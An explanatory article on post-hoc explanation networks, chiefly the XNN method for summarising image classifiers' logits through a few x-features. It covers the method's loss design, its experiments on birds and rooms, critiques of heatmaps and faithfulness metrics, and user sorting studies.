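# Post-hoc explanation networks: summarising a deep network's decisions in a few readable features

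## What an explanation network is and what it is meant to do

A post-hoc explanation network is a neural network trained to reproduce the outputs of another network, the decision network, through a small set of features that people can inspect one at a time. "Post-hoc" means only that researchers train it after the decision network has learned its task. The decision network does not change. The explanation network takes in numbers computed inside the decision network or, in some designs, the same inputs the decision network receives.

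People want such explanations because a network can give right answers for bad reasons. Fuxin Li, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, and his colleagues examined a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays and found that it relied partly on lettering printed on the images. One of the letters was a large "R" that marked the right side of the picture (Frandzel, 2022, *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*). *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the team's review of its own work, reports that the network had learned from more than 10,000 images and that for some patients the printed character alone was enough to produce a COVID-19 diagnosis. Removing the characters from the data made the classifiers generalise significantly better.

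### From pixels to a score

Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, use a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into 200 species. The classifier is a version of VGG19, a standard image network. Each of its layers turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers a layer produces for a given photograph are its activations. According to the usual account, given by Gunning (2017) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the early layers respond to simple shapes, later ones to more complex structures and the last ones to abstract concepts.

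The network's final scores, one per species, are called logits, and each is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. For language models, whose classes are words or pieces of words, *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) gives the logit as the dot product *z · u*, where *z* is the list of activations and *u* is the list of weights for one class. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes.

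Explanation methods often work with a class's logit because its probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose there are only two species and the goldfinch logit is 8. The goldfinch probability is about 95 percent if the other logit is 5, but it falls to 50 percent if the other logit is 8, even though the evidence for a goldfinch is the same.

In VGG19 the layer before the logits has 4,096 activations. A list of all 4,096 products that add up to the goldfinch score would describe the last step exactly but be useless to a birdwatcher. Each product depends on many earlier layers, and a single unit may respond to several things that a person would keep apart. Qi and colleagues contrast this with a dictionary entry, which has the form "A is something because of B, C, and D". For example, a bird has feathers, wings and a beak. Such a reason is short, and its parts are concepts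 the reader already knows or can learn. Choosing only the best of the network's own units would still not give a short explanation, since earlier research that Qi and colleagues cite found that each object class needed at least dozens of them.

### A second network with a narrow middle

An explanation network passes information through a bottleneck, a layer with only a few dimensions. In XNN, the Oregon State design, the explanation network takes the activations of one layer of the decision network, compresses them into a few values called x-features, and predicts the logit as a weighted sum of those values. Training adjusts the compression and the weights in this sum but keeps the decision network's weights fixed.

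In an invented example, three features have weights 3, 2 and −1 for the class "goldfinch", and people who have looked at many examples agree to call these features "gold on the wing", "red forehead" and "streaked breast".

| Photograph | Gold on the wing (×3) | Red forehead (×2) | Streaked breast (×−1) | Explanation network's output | Decision network's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult goldfinch | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
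| Young goldfinch | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Siskin, a different species | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

For the adult bird, the sum is 6.0 + 3.0 − 0.2 = 8.8, so gold on the wing contributes most of the score. Training reduces the loss, which is the average squared gap between the last two columns, here (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.02.

The explanation network is trained to match the decision network's output rather than the true label because a faithful copy has to reproduce the decision network's mistakes. For example, the decision network gives the siskin a higher goldfinch score than it gives the young goldfinch, even though the siskin is not a goldfinch. If the researchers trained the explanation network on the correct species names, it would learn to score the siskin low and would describe a different, better classifier.

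The weighted sum at the end is a deliberate restriction. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that whatever maps an explanation to an output represents the mental work a person must do to infer the output from the explanation, and so should be as simple as possible. Anyone can add three products. If another network with hidden layers computed the logit from the features, the features might look just as clear, but nobody could see how they led to the answer.

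An explanation network can also reproduce the goldfinch logit perfectly without explaining it, if the bottleneck's only feature is that logit itself. Every design therefore needs a further constraint on the features. XNN also requires them to reconstruct part of the layer they came from.

Unlike a plain heatmap, which marks the regions of one image that most influence an output, XNN's features hold for a whole class. A heatmap was enough for the X-ray classifier, because a bright patch over a printed letter showed what the classifier was using. A bright patch on a bird's head is harder to interpret, since it might mean the red forehead, the shape of the beak or the ring round the eye. Kumar and Ahuja object that heatmaps show where a model attends but not what it recognises there. XNN still uses heatmaps to display its features, one map per feature, but the same feature can be followed from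 photograph to photograph. On one European goldfinch, two x-features contributed about 63 and 15 to the score, and the researchers could read them as golden feathers and a red forehead. Those names came from people looking at the maps, not from the training.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

Researchers in this area use "sparse" to mean very different things. It can mean that there are few features in total, as when Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe Oregon State's method as yielding a "sparse set" of features. A bottleneck with five features is sparse in this sense even if all five are active on every image.

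"Sparse" can also mean that few features are active on any one input, however many exist. A sparse autoencoder is sparse in this sense. It rebuilds a network's activations from a large dictionary of features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies several such autoencoders, including the Top-K kind, which keeps only the K strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. A dictionary might hold 16,000 features and use 30 at a time, so a reader would have only 30 to consider for any one input but thousands to learn overall.

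"Sparse" has a different meaning in XNN's "sparse reconstruction", where the explanation network has to rebuild only some of the 4,096 original activations and can ignore the others with little penalty. This kind of sparsity applies to the training target and does not by itself make an explanation shorter.

### Explaining afterwards or building it in

The alternative to a post-hoc explanation is a model that computes its predictions from readable features. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts concepts that people have labelled, then computes its answer from them. The explanation is part of the computation, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it.

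For years the standard objection to inherently interpretable models was that they perform worse. A chart in Gunning and Aha's account of the DARPA programme shows the most accurate methods as the least explainable, though they call the chart "notional", and Kumar and Ahuja still write that inherently interpretable models often perform worse. Recent evidence weakens the objection. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer just before its output and a library of over 33,000 concepts. Its average benchmark performance came within about 10 percent of that of open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer took up 4 percent of the parameters, and the penalty for including it did not grow with scale.

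This doesn't help with a network that is already trained and in use. Post-hoc methods are meant for such networks, but their weakness is that the network being explained was never trained to be explainable. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a sparse feature may reconstruct an activation well without corresponding to any causal unit in the model's computation.

### Matching outputs, reflecting the computation, making sense to people

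Evaluating an explanation network involves several separate questions, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

The easiest property of an explanation network to measure is how well its outputs match the decision network's. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines "target-model fidelity" using the average squared difference between the two networks' predictions over a stated collection of inputs. Measuring it requires the decision network's predictions but no access to its insides. A different collection of inputs can give a different result.

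A close match to the network's predictions also does not guarantee accurate predictions of real outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Against the real costs it scored only 0.67, while the network scored 0.87 and a linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. The copy had therefore lost the network's advantage over an ordinary linear model. This is one small dataset, so the size of the gap means little, but the result is a good reason not to treat a close copy of the network as knowledge about insurance.

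Comparing an explanation network's outputs with those of the original network cannot show whether the explanation reflects how the original network reached them. For example, two programs can multiply numbers correctly and give the same answers, even if one uses repeated addition and the other looks up a table. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that two scientific models can compute the same input-output map even if only one shares the inner structure of the phenomenon it models.

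Chlenski and colleagues measured how much agreement on answers can differ from agreement on the grounds for them. They gave eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared each pair of models on how strongly they favoured "yes". The median r², the share of variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for, was 0.718. When they deleted parts of the prompt, a sentence at a time, and compared how much each deletion shifted the models' answers, the median fell to 0.451. Even the higher figure somewhat overstates the models' agreement, because part of it can come from both models getting the questions right. For one pair, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, agreement on outputs was 0.66 overall but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the groups of questions that shared a correct answer. These models were not trained to imitate one another, so the figures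 do not apply to explanation networks, but an explanation network can likewise give the same answers as the network it explains on different grounds.

The word "faithfulness" covers both of these questions, which causes confusion. In the XNN work it means reproducing the decision network's predictions. Kumar and Ahuja define it as reflecting the model's internal computation, but they too test it by comparing outputs, which they first compute from the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

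Researchers often test whether people understand an explanation by measuring simulatability, which is whether a person who has seen the explanation can predict the model's output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants on models that behaved identically and differed only in how many input features they had and whether people could see their workings. Participants were better at predicting the output of a model with few features and visible workings. However, they were no better at following it when it was right, and seeing the workings made them worse at catching a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could alter the inputs and watch the predictions and explanations change, but their ability to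 predict the model's output on new examples stayed only slightly above guessing, even for linear models.

However, Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide deck on the DARPA programme, reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, based on user studies with 12,700 participants in total. Those studies covered many systems and tasks. The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues held the model's behaviour constant, so they are better evidence of the effect of visibility alone.

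### DARPA's programme and the Oregon State team

The idea of copying a trained network into something simpler dates back to at least the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik were extracting decision trees from neural networks. The explanation network in the form described above came out of a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began in May 2017. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page, the programme aims to make models more explainable without losing accuracy, and to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them.

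Gunning and Aha list three strategies the agency had in mind. "Deep explanation" changes deep learning to yield more explainable features, "interpretable models" have a readable structure from the start, and "model induction" infers an approximate model of a black box by experimenting on it. An explanation network combines elements of deep explanation and model induction, since it draws its features from inside the deep network and trains them to copy that network's behaviour. Gunning's slides put Oregon State under deep explanation. The agency also insisted that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps its users, so measuring it requires experiments with people.

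Oregon State University announced the grant as $6.5 million over four years for eight computer science professors, with Alan Fern as principal investigator; Frandzel later put it at $7.1 million. The team originally planned to explain software agents that played a real-time strategy game, with one explanation network for each network that made a choice in the game. Gunning and Aha described the x-features as "not initially human interpretable", and experts were to attach descriptions to them afterwards. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addressed that naming step for classifiers, with a separate explanation network for each class.

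Qi and colleagues chose to leave human vocabulary out of the training. They reasoned that people and machines may not draw inferences in the same way, and that a network might one day detect, say, early cancer from patterns that doctors have no word for. An explanation limited to existing words would miss such patterns. The researchers acknowledge that the features do not always correspond to human concepts and that users may find them hard to interpret.

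## XNN: explaining bird and room classifiers with five features

Zhongang Qi and Fuxin Li introduced XNN, the Oregon State explanation network, in a 2017 workshop paper. They published the full account with Saeed Khorram in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. In it, they describe XNN as a first attempt "with some successes and failures" and document both.

For the bird classifier, XNN takes the first of VGG19's two layers of 4,096 activations as input. Layers of 800, 100 and five units compress them into five x-features, and a weighted sum of the five estimates the logit for one species. The researchers trained a separate explanation network for each species. Five features could hardly represent the scores of 200 species at once, and a reader would lose track if there were many more.

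### Why matching the logit is not enough

The first part of the training loss is the faithfulness loss, the average squared difference between XNN's estimate and the decision network's logit. Training on this loss alone allows the useless solution described in the previous section, an x-feature that copies the logit. An earlier version of the paper by Qi and colleagues calls such an explanation "perfectly faithful but not interpretable", since it amounts to saying that a bird is a goldfinch because its goldfinch score is high.

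A wider bottleneck does not help, since the extra features can be further copies. In the paper's example with three features, trained with only the faithfulness loss, the first two features came out very similar, and only one feature contributed positively to the score.

### Rebuilding part of the layer

XNN has a second output to make the x-features carry more information than the logit. A decoder reconstructs the 4,096 original activations from the five x-features. A copy of the logit would reconstruct them poorly, because many different photographs have the same goldfinch score.

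However, the layer is used to classify all 200 species, and much of the information in it is irrelevant to goldfinches. If the x-features had to reconstruct every activation, they would have to encode that information too. Qi and colleagues therefore allow the decoder to leave some activations unreconstructed, and call the resulting network a Sparse Reconstruction Autoencoder (SRAE).

For each activation, let Q be the average squared error of its reconstruction over the training photographs. An ordinary autoencoder minimises the average of the Qs. SRAE minimises the average of log(1 + *q*Q), where *q* is a positive number that the researchers choose. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a large error raises this average only slightly more than a moderate one does.

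In an invented case with four activations and *q* = 10, one decoder rebuilds all four equally badly, and the other rebuilds three perfectly but does not rebuild the fourth at all.

| Decoder | Q for the four activations | Average Q | Average log(1 + 10Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds everything roughly | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| Rebuilds three, ignores one | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.50 | 1.03 |

The squared penalty favours the first decoder and the log penalty favours the second. Reducing an activation's Q by 1 always lowers the squared penalty by the same amount. The log penalty falls by 2.40 when Q goes from 1 to 0, but by only 0.18 when Q goes from 6 to 5, so training does little to improve activations that are already poorly rebuilt. Qi and colleagues don't specify which activations the network should rebuild. They expect training to favour those relevant to the logit, because the same five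 x-features have to both predict the logit and rebuild the activations, with no spare capacity.

The last part of the loss, the pull-away term, discourages the x-features from duplicating one another. Each x-feature's values across the training photographs form a vector, and the term is the average squared cosine over all pairs of these vectors. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if one vector is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if they are perpendicular.

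In the invented goldfinch table of the previous section, "gold on the wing" has the values 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9, and "red forehead" has 1.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Their cosine is 0.68 and its square is 0.46. The average squared cosine over the three pairs of features is 0.40. The gold and the streaks have the highest cosine, 0.83; they are different things, but both are present in all three photographs. The pull-away term thus penalises distinct concepts that tend to occur together, as well as true duplicates.

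The whole loss is

average of (estimate − logit)² + β × average of log(1 + *q*Q) + η × average squared cosine,

where the first average runs over photographs, the second over activations and the third over pairs of x-features. The numbers β and η set how much the second and third parts count.

This loss discourages the useless solution but doesn't strictly exclude it. If one x-feature copies the logit and has all the weight in the final sum, the estimate of the logit is perfect, and the other four features can have zero weight and serve only the decoder. The decoder does as well as before, because remixing five numbers into five others loses no information as long as the decoder can undo the remix. Some remix always keeps the copy of the logit and makes all five features perpendicular to each other. If x-features can take negative values, such a network therefore does at least as well on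 the loss as one whose five features all contribute to the estimate.

In practice the trained networks fell somewhere in between. For twelve bird species, *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* counts how many x-features it takes to account for 90 percent of the positive part of the score. The average per photograph ranged from 1.22 for the northern fulmar to 2.93 for the green jay, so a single x-feature was enough for most fulmar photographs. Qi and colleagues also found that going beyond five x-features only produced features with zero weight. They take this as a sign that recognising one species may not depend on many high-level features, but the same result would be expected if the extra features served only the decoder.

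### From five numbers to five heatmaps

Each x-feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its activation. For the European goldfinch, the golden feathers contributed 63.1 and the red forehead 15.2. The balance was more even for a green-tailed towhee, with 37.2 for green feathers and 28.5 for a red crown. The goldfinch figures add up to 78.3, which is above the reported usual range of 0 to 50 for the logits, so either other features subtracted a good deal or this bird had an unusually high score.

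People interpret the features with heatmaps from ExcitationBP, a method that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It starts at one unit with a share of 1 and passes this share down through the network. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to activation times weight, and inputs with negative weights get nothing. For example, if a unit has inputs with activations 2, 1 and 4 and weights 3, 2 and −1, the positive products are 6 and 2, so the inputs receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0 of the unit's share. The method repeats this down to a convolutional layer, whose units correspond to places in the image, and adds up the shares at each place to produce the heatmap.

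XNN uses the contrastive version of the method, which also computes shares for an imaginary unit with all the weights reversed in sign. In the example, that unit would give its whole share to the third input. Subtracting its shares from the original ones leaves 0.75, 0.25 and −1. The method passes these differences down and keeps only the positive parts of the final map. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, where the plain map for "elephant" also lit up the zebra, while the contrastive map highlighted the elephant more clearly.

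*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) later cast doubt on these heatmaps by showing that methods of this kind can produce almost the same map whichever output they are supposed to explain. Each step down the network multiplies the shares by a table of non-negative numbers. After many multiplications, the result tends toward one fixed pattern, and the starting point affects only its overall strength. On 200 ImageNet photographs, maps for the correct class and for a random class were nearly identical.

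The contrastive version reduces the problem by introducing negative numbers at the top, but Sixt and colleagues warn that with more fully connected layers below that point, the maps would again stop depending on the class. XNN adds such layers, with 100 and 800 units, between the x-features and VGG19. Sixt and colleagues did not test XNN. Its five maps for one photograph do differ from one another, but this is not evidence that any of them marks what its feature depends on.

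The Oregon State team reached a similar view. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* concedes that ExcitationBP was "not always reliable", even though it scored well at locating objects. Such heatmaps tend to highlight strong edges whether or not the classification depends on them. Objects usually have strong edges, so the heatmaps still mark the object's location. The team concluded that explaining a whole class first requires reliable explanations of single images, and it moved on to building better heatmaps.

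### The experiments on birds and rooms

The bird photographs came from CUB-200-2011, a standard collection with 200 species. For each species, the researchers trained XNN on 50 photographs of that species and 8,000 of others, weighting the 50 more heavily. They tested it on the remaining 8 to 10 photographs of the species and 2,000 of others.

The second decision network was a VGG16 trained to recognise scenes from the Places365 collection. The researchers explained ten of its classes, all rooms, such as bathroom, kitchen and waiting room. Each class had 4,000 positive and 20,000 negative training images, and about 1,000 positive and 4,000 negative test images. XNN again had five x-features per class.

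They compared XNN with four alternatives. The first was a similar network trained on the faithfulness loss alone. The second, a stacked autoencoder, had the faithfulness loss and ordinary reconstruction of the whole layer. The third had only reconstruction and no faithfulness loss. The fourth was Lasso, a linear regression that sets most of its weights to zero and so selects a few of the network's own units. These are the results on the test images:

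| Method | Birds: average logit error | Birds: predictions unchanged | Rooms: average logit error | Rooms: predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNN | 0.17 | 99.99% | 1.03 | 94.79% |
| Faithfulness loss only | 0.13 | 100.0% | 0.87 | 94.86% |
| Stacked autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.98% | 1.55 | 93.29% |
| Lasso | 3.79 | 71.53% | 4.34 | 88.55% |
| Reconstruction only | 4.00 | 69.28% | 4.66 | 88.42% |

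The network trained on faithfulness alone matched the logits best because nothing else competed for its five features. It is also the most susceptible to the useless solution. XNN's extra terms made its match to the logits only slightly worse, by 0.04 of a logit on birds and 0.15 on rooms. Reconstruction alone failed because the directions in which the activations vary most mostly don't separate one species from the rest.

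An error of 0.17 is small on a scale of 0 to 50, but it affects probabilities more than that comparison suggests. Adding *x* to one logit multiplies the odds of its class by *e*^*x*, so an error of 0.17 changes the odds by nearly a fifth, and the average error on rooms, 1.03, changes them by a factor of 2.8. Similarly, in a more recent benchmark by Kumar and Ahuja with five concepts per class, a sparse autoencoder reduced the logit error considerably but still had trouble reproducing the predicted probabilities.

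Lasso did poorly even with many more features. On a sample of 30 species, its error was 3.70 with an average of eight units per species, 1.84 with 68, and 1.03 with 232. Even the lowest of these was six times XNN's average error with five x-features. For rooms, Lasso needed 1,782 of the 4,096 units to bring its error down to 1.31, which was still higher than XNN's. Qi and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible to explain the prediction by picking a few existing units from this layer.

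However, the comparison favours XNN in two ways. First, VGG19 has another layer between the one Lasso used and the logits, so even a weighted sum of all 4,096 units need not match a logit exactly. A weighted sum of all the units in the layer directly before the logits would match, and later researchers had more success with sparse sums there. Second, Lasso's features are single units, whereas each x-feature can draw on every unit through two hidden layers. The part of XNN that computes the five x-features has about 3.4 million weights. The sum of the x-features is easy to read, but the computation that produces them is as opaque as the layers it stands in for.

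### What 99.99 percent means

The researchers measured the share of unchanged predictions by replacing the logit of one species with XNN's estimate, leaving the other 199 logits alone and checking whether the predicted species changed. For a photograph of another species, the replaced logit is normally far below the highest, and an error changes the prediction only if it raises this logit above all the others. With 2,000 such photographs and at most 10 of the species itself, an explanation network that always returned a very low score would leave about 99.5 percent of the predictions unchanged, even though it would fail on nearly every photograph of the species it was supposed to explain.

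The figures for Lasso and for reconstruction alone, 71.5 and 69.3 percent, are far below what that useless network would get. If the test followed the published formula, these two methods must have scored other birds so high that more than a quarter of the predictions flipped. This could happen, because the extra weight on positives in training would push up a badly fitting model's estimates. But it would be surprising for methods whose average error is about 4 on a scale of 50, and the researchers may have given positives more weight in the test than the formula indicates. The logit errors, 0.17 against 3.79 and 4.00, are a better guide to how much the methods differed.

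Photographs of the right species provide more direct evidence. For each of its twelve species, *Interactive Naming* reports the decision network's accuracy with the original logit and with XNN's estimate in its place. The accuracy was the same for eleven species. For the green jay it rose from 94.7 to 96.5 percent, a difference of one photograph out of 57. XNN therefore matched the decision network closely on these photographs, 691 in all. But most of the species had about 60 photographs, nearly all that the collection contains, so XNN had probably been trained on most of them. Accuracy would also stay the same if XNN's estimate corrected some decisions and introduced an equal number of errors.

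Both tests replaced one logit at a time. If all 200 were replaced together, errors in the logits of the two leading species could add up and reverse a close decision. Errors of this size would probably change few predictions, but neither paper reports how many.

The result for rooms is weaker than it looks. A fifth of the test images were positives, so a network that always returned a very low score would leave roughly 80 percent of the predictions unchanged, or more if VGG16 itself missed some of the rooms. XNN left 94.8 percent unchanged, which is clearly better than that baseline but not a near-perfect copy of VGG16. About 260 of the 5,000 test images per room changed class, and if most of these were positives, XNN misclassified a substantial share of the images showing the room it was explaining.

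Even a good score on this test would give little information about the x-features themselves, as the network trained on faithfulness alone shows. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) likewise finds that, in a related family of models, accurate final predictions did not show that the intermediate concepts were the intended ones.

### Do the features show different things?

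Qi and colleagues measured the x-features' heatmaps to compare the features without asking people. Orthogonality is the extent to which the heatmaps of different x-features fall on different places. To measure it, the researchers put the correlation between each pair of heatmaps in a table P, with ones on the diagonal. O1 is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in P, minus the square root of the number of features. O2 is the negative logarithm of P's determinant, which grows without limit as one heatmap becomes predictable from the others. Both measures are zero if the heatmaps are uncorrelated.

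Locality describes how many parts of a bird, or objects in a room, a feature covers. The bird photographs come with 15 labelled parts, each marked by a single point. The researchers assigned the area around each point to that part, giving less weight to pixels farther away, and counted everything outside the bird as a sixteenth part, "context". For each x-feature, they calculated the share of its heatmap that fell on each part, averaged these shares over photographs, and took their entropy. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of parts, which ranges from 1 for a feature that falls only on the beak, for example, to 16 for one spread evenly over all the parts.

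| Heatmaps from | Birds: O1 | Birds: O2 | Birds: locality (effective parts) | Rooms: O1 | Rooms: O2 | Rooms: locality (effective objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNN | 0.66 | 2.43 | 1.97 (7.2) | 0.23 | 0.56 | 2.72 (15.2) |
| Faithfulness loss only | 0.98 | 4.91 | 2.44 (11.4) | 0.35 | 0.89 | 2.78 (16.0) |
| Stacked autoencoder | 0.88 | 3.51 | 2.20 (9.0) | 0.46 | 1.08 | 2.78 (16.2) |
| Lasso | 1.21 | 3.99 | 2.11 (8.2) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 2.73 (15.3) |
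| Reconstruction only | 0.63 | 2.39 | 2.12 (8.4) | 0.27 | 0.59 | 2.76 (15.8) |
| The logit itself, one heatmap | – | – | 2.57 (13.0) | – | – | 2.76 (15.8) |

On birds, the extra loss terms reduced the typical correlation between heatmaps from about 0.52, for the network trained on faithfulness alone, to about 0.41, which corresponds to an O1 of 0.66 with five features. They also reduced the effective number of parts from 11.4 to 7.2. The 4,096 units of the original layer averaged almost exactly the same number of parts as XNN, so the researchers suspect that 7 is close to the limit for this layer.

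Seven parts out of fifteen is still a lot for something meant to be one concept, as reviewers of the paper noted. They also questioned whether features should be local at all. According to the team's review, the count is high partly because six of the fifteen parts lie on the bird's small head, where a blurred heatmap easily spills from one part to the next.

The gain in locality almost disappears on rooms. XNN's features covered an effective 15.2 objects, against 15.8 for a single heatmap of the logit and 15.3 for the units that Lasso picked. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the labels. The room images have 173 object categories, around 15 of them for things found on a bed, so the measure spreads a feature that always falls on the bed across "blanket", "comforter", "cushion", "pillow" and "sheet". They may well be right, but then the measure cannot show that XNN's features are local on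 rooms, and the only evidence in XNN's favour there is the lower correlations between heatmaps.

The researchers also tested whether the highlighted regions suffice for the decision. They blacked out everything outside the heatmaps, used an algorithm to fill in the missing areas and gave the result to the bird classifier. The classifier was right 88.0 percent of the time on the original photographs of 30 species. In the earlier version of the paper, Qi and colleagues kept every pixel whose heatmap value was at least 5 percent of the heatmap's maximum. With that threshold, accuracy was 84.3 percent using XNN's five heatmaps and 67.4 percent using a single heatmap of the logit.

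But five heatmaps together can cover more of the image than one. In the journal version, the researchers kept the same number of pixels for both methods, and XNN's advantage nearly vanished. XNN's figure was 74.6 percent against 73.8 with 500 pixels, and 83.0 against 82.6 with 1,000. Most of the original gain evidently came from showing the classifier more of the bird. XNN's heatmaps divide the important region among several features, but they are hardly better at finding it.

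### Earlier layers

XNN works on a layer close to the output, after most of the decision network's computation. Qi and colleagues also attached a convolutional version of XNN to five earlier points in VGG19, one after each block of convolutional layers. The average logit error on test images fell from 10.9 after the first block to 4.0 after the fifth. Even 4.0 is no better than the error from reconstruction alone, and the researchers write that without faithfulness XNN "is no longer an explanation" of the decision network.

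On training images the error after the first block was only 2.6, so the network had largely memorised its examples. Fifty photographs per species are few for this purpose. The design may also be at fault, because its filters combined activations at each place in the image separately, and only its final layer could combine them across places. The information is certainly present after the fifth block, because VGG19 computes the next layer, on which XNN does so well, from that block's output alone.

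The method did somewhat better on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with a test error of 2.0. For the digit 4, the most important feature was a pair of vertical lines, followed by a horizontal line in the middle. Horizontal lines at the top or bottom counted against a 4. This result is easy to understand but comes from a much simpler problem. For the bird classifier, XNN explains how the score follows from features computed near the end of the network. It relies on the heatmaps to show how those features arise from the pixels.

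### Lamps, rectangles and woodpeckers

Some of the x-features for rooms surprised the researchers. For kitchens, one feature highlighted cupboards and kitchenware, but another consistently highlighted lamps, when they had expected it to highlight the stove. For bedrooms, one feature highlighted the bed and another the rectangular corners of picture frames and windows. The researchers consider such surprises an advantage of training without human vocabulary.

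An obvious test would have been to remove the lamps from kitchen photographs and see whether the score dropped. Without it, the only evidence that the classifier uses lighting is heatmaps from a method prone to highlighting conspicuous edges, which lamps and picture frames have many of. The X-ray case in the previous section is more convincing because the team checked that the printed character alone could produce the diagnosis.

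The rectangles also show a problem with preferring local features. A feature that responds to corners all over a room scores badly on the locality measure, even if corners are what the classifier uses. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) criticises explanation methods of this type for assuming that concepts are small and belong to a single class. XNN explains one class at a time, so 200 species have 1,000 separate x-features, and nothing connects the goldfinch's red forehead with the towhee's red crown. In the model *FaCT* proposes, all classes share the same concepts.

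The failure the Oregon State team took most seriously involved the downy woodpecker. Males have a red spot on the head and females do not. XNN's first feature marked the red spot on males, but marked stripes on the head and body on females. The second feature marked the body stripes in both sexes. Anyone who looked only at males and named the first feature "red spot" would have chosen a name that didn't fit females.

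*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* traces this to the loss. Suppose a class has six photographs, three with property A and three with property B, and either property is enough for the classifier. A single x-feature meaning "A or B" then predicts the score perfectly. It also satisfies the pull-away term, which compares features only with each other and doesn't penalise mixing within a feature. The team found such mergers in many of its experiments. Preventing them would require a loss term for whether a feature means one thing to a person. The team knew of no good way to compute that automatically, so it asked people to sort the heatmaps into groups by hand.

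## Two studies of whether people understand XNN's features

The Oregon State researchers tested XNN in two studies with people. In a sorting study, participants used x-feature heatmaps to group unlabelled photographs. In a naming study, participants grouped the heatmaps and named each group.

### Sorting gulls and cancer cells

Qi and colleagues chose two sets of images whose classes untrained people were likely to find hard to tell apart. One set had photographs of four species of gull (California, herring, slaty-backed and western), and the other had microscope images of four types of breast cancer cell. Each species or cell type had 50 images. For each set, the researchers trained a single XNN with seven x-features to cover all four classes, instead of one XNN per class.

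Thirty people took part. Most were between 18 and 30, and 77 percent had never taken a course in artificial intelligence. They first sorted images with no aid. They then completed two more stages in random order, one with a single heatmap per image, computed by ExcitationBP from the network's output, and the other with the seven x-feature heatmaps. In every stage, each person sorted ten gull photographs and ten cell images, taken from a handful of batches that the researchers had drawn at random beforehand.

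Fourteen other people later did the unaided stage and then a stage with single heatmaps from DeepLIFT, the only method of its type that passed the tests by Sixt and colleagues. ExcitationBP failed those tests.

### How to score a batch of ten

The researchers scored each sorting by its purity, the fraction of images that had the most common label in their group. The labels were the network's predictions, not the true species, so a person who put a herring gull among the western gulls got credit if the network had made the same mistake.

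In this invented example, a person has sorted ten gulls into four groups:

| Group | Species according to the network | Images with the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | California, California, herring | 2 |
| 2 | herring, herring, slaty-backed | 2 |
| 3 | slaty-backed, western | 1 |
| 4 | western, California | 1 |

The purity is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent, even though groups 3 and 4 are complete mixtures. Every group adds at least one image to the count, so sorting ten images into four groups always gives a purity of at least 40 percent.

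Random sorting does better than that minimum. If the ten labels split 3, 3, 2 and 2, and a person puts the images at random into groups of the same sizes, purity averages 54 percent. If the labels and group sizes also vary at random, it averages 59 percent. With hundreds of images in four equally common classes, random sorting would score a little over 25 percent. Purity also rises with the number of groups, and ten groups of one image each would score 100 percent.

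### People sorted gulls better with XNN

These are the average scores:

| Images | No aid | Single heatmap, ExcitationBP | Single heatmap, DeepLIFT (other participants) | XNN, seven heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulls | 56% | 62% | 57.8% | 72% |
| Cancer cells | 75% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 79% |

XNN's advantage over the single heatmaps was statistically significant for both sets of images. Its advantage over no aid was significant for the gulls but not for the cells.

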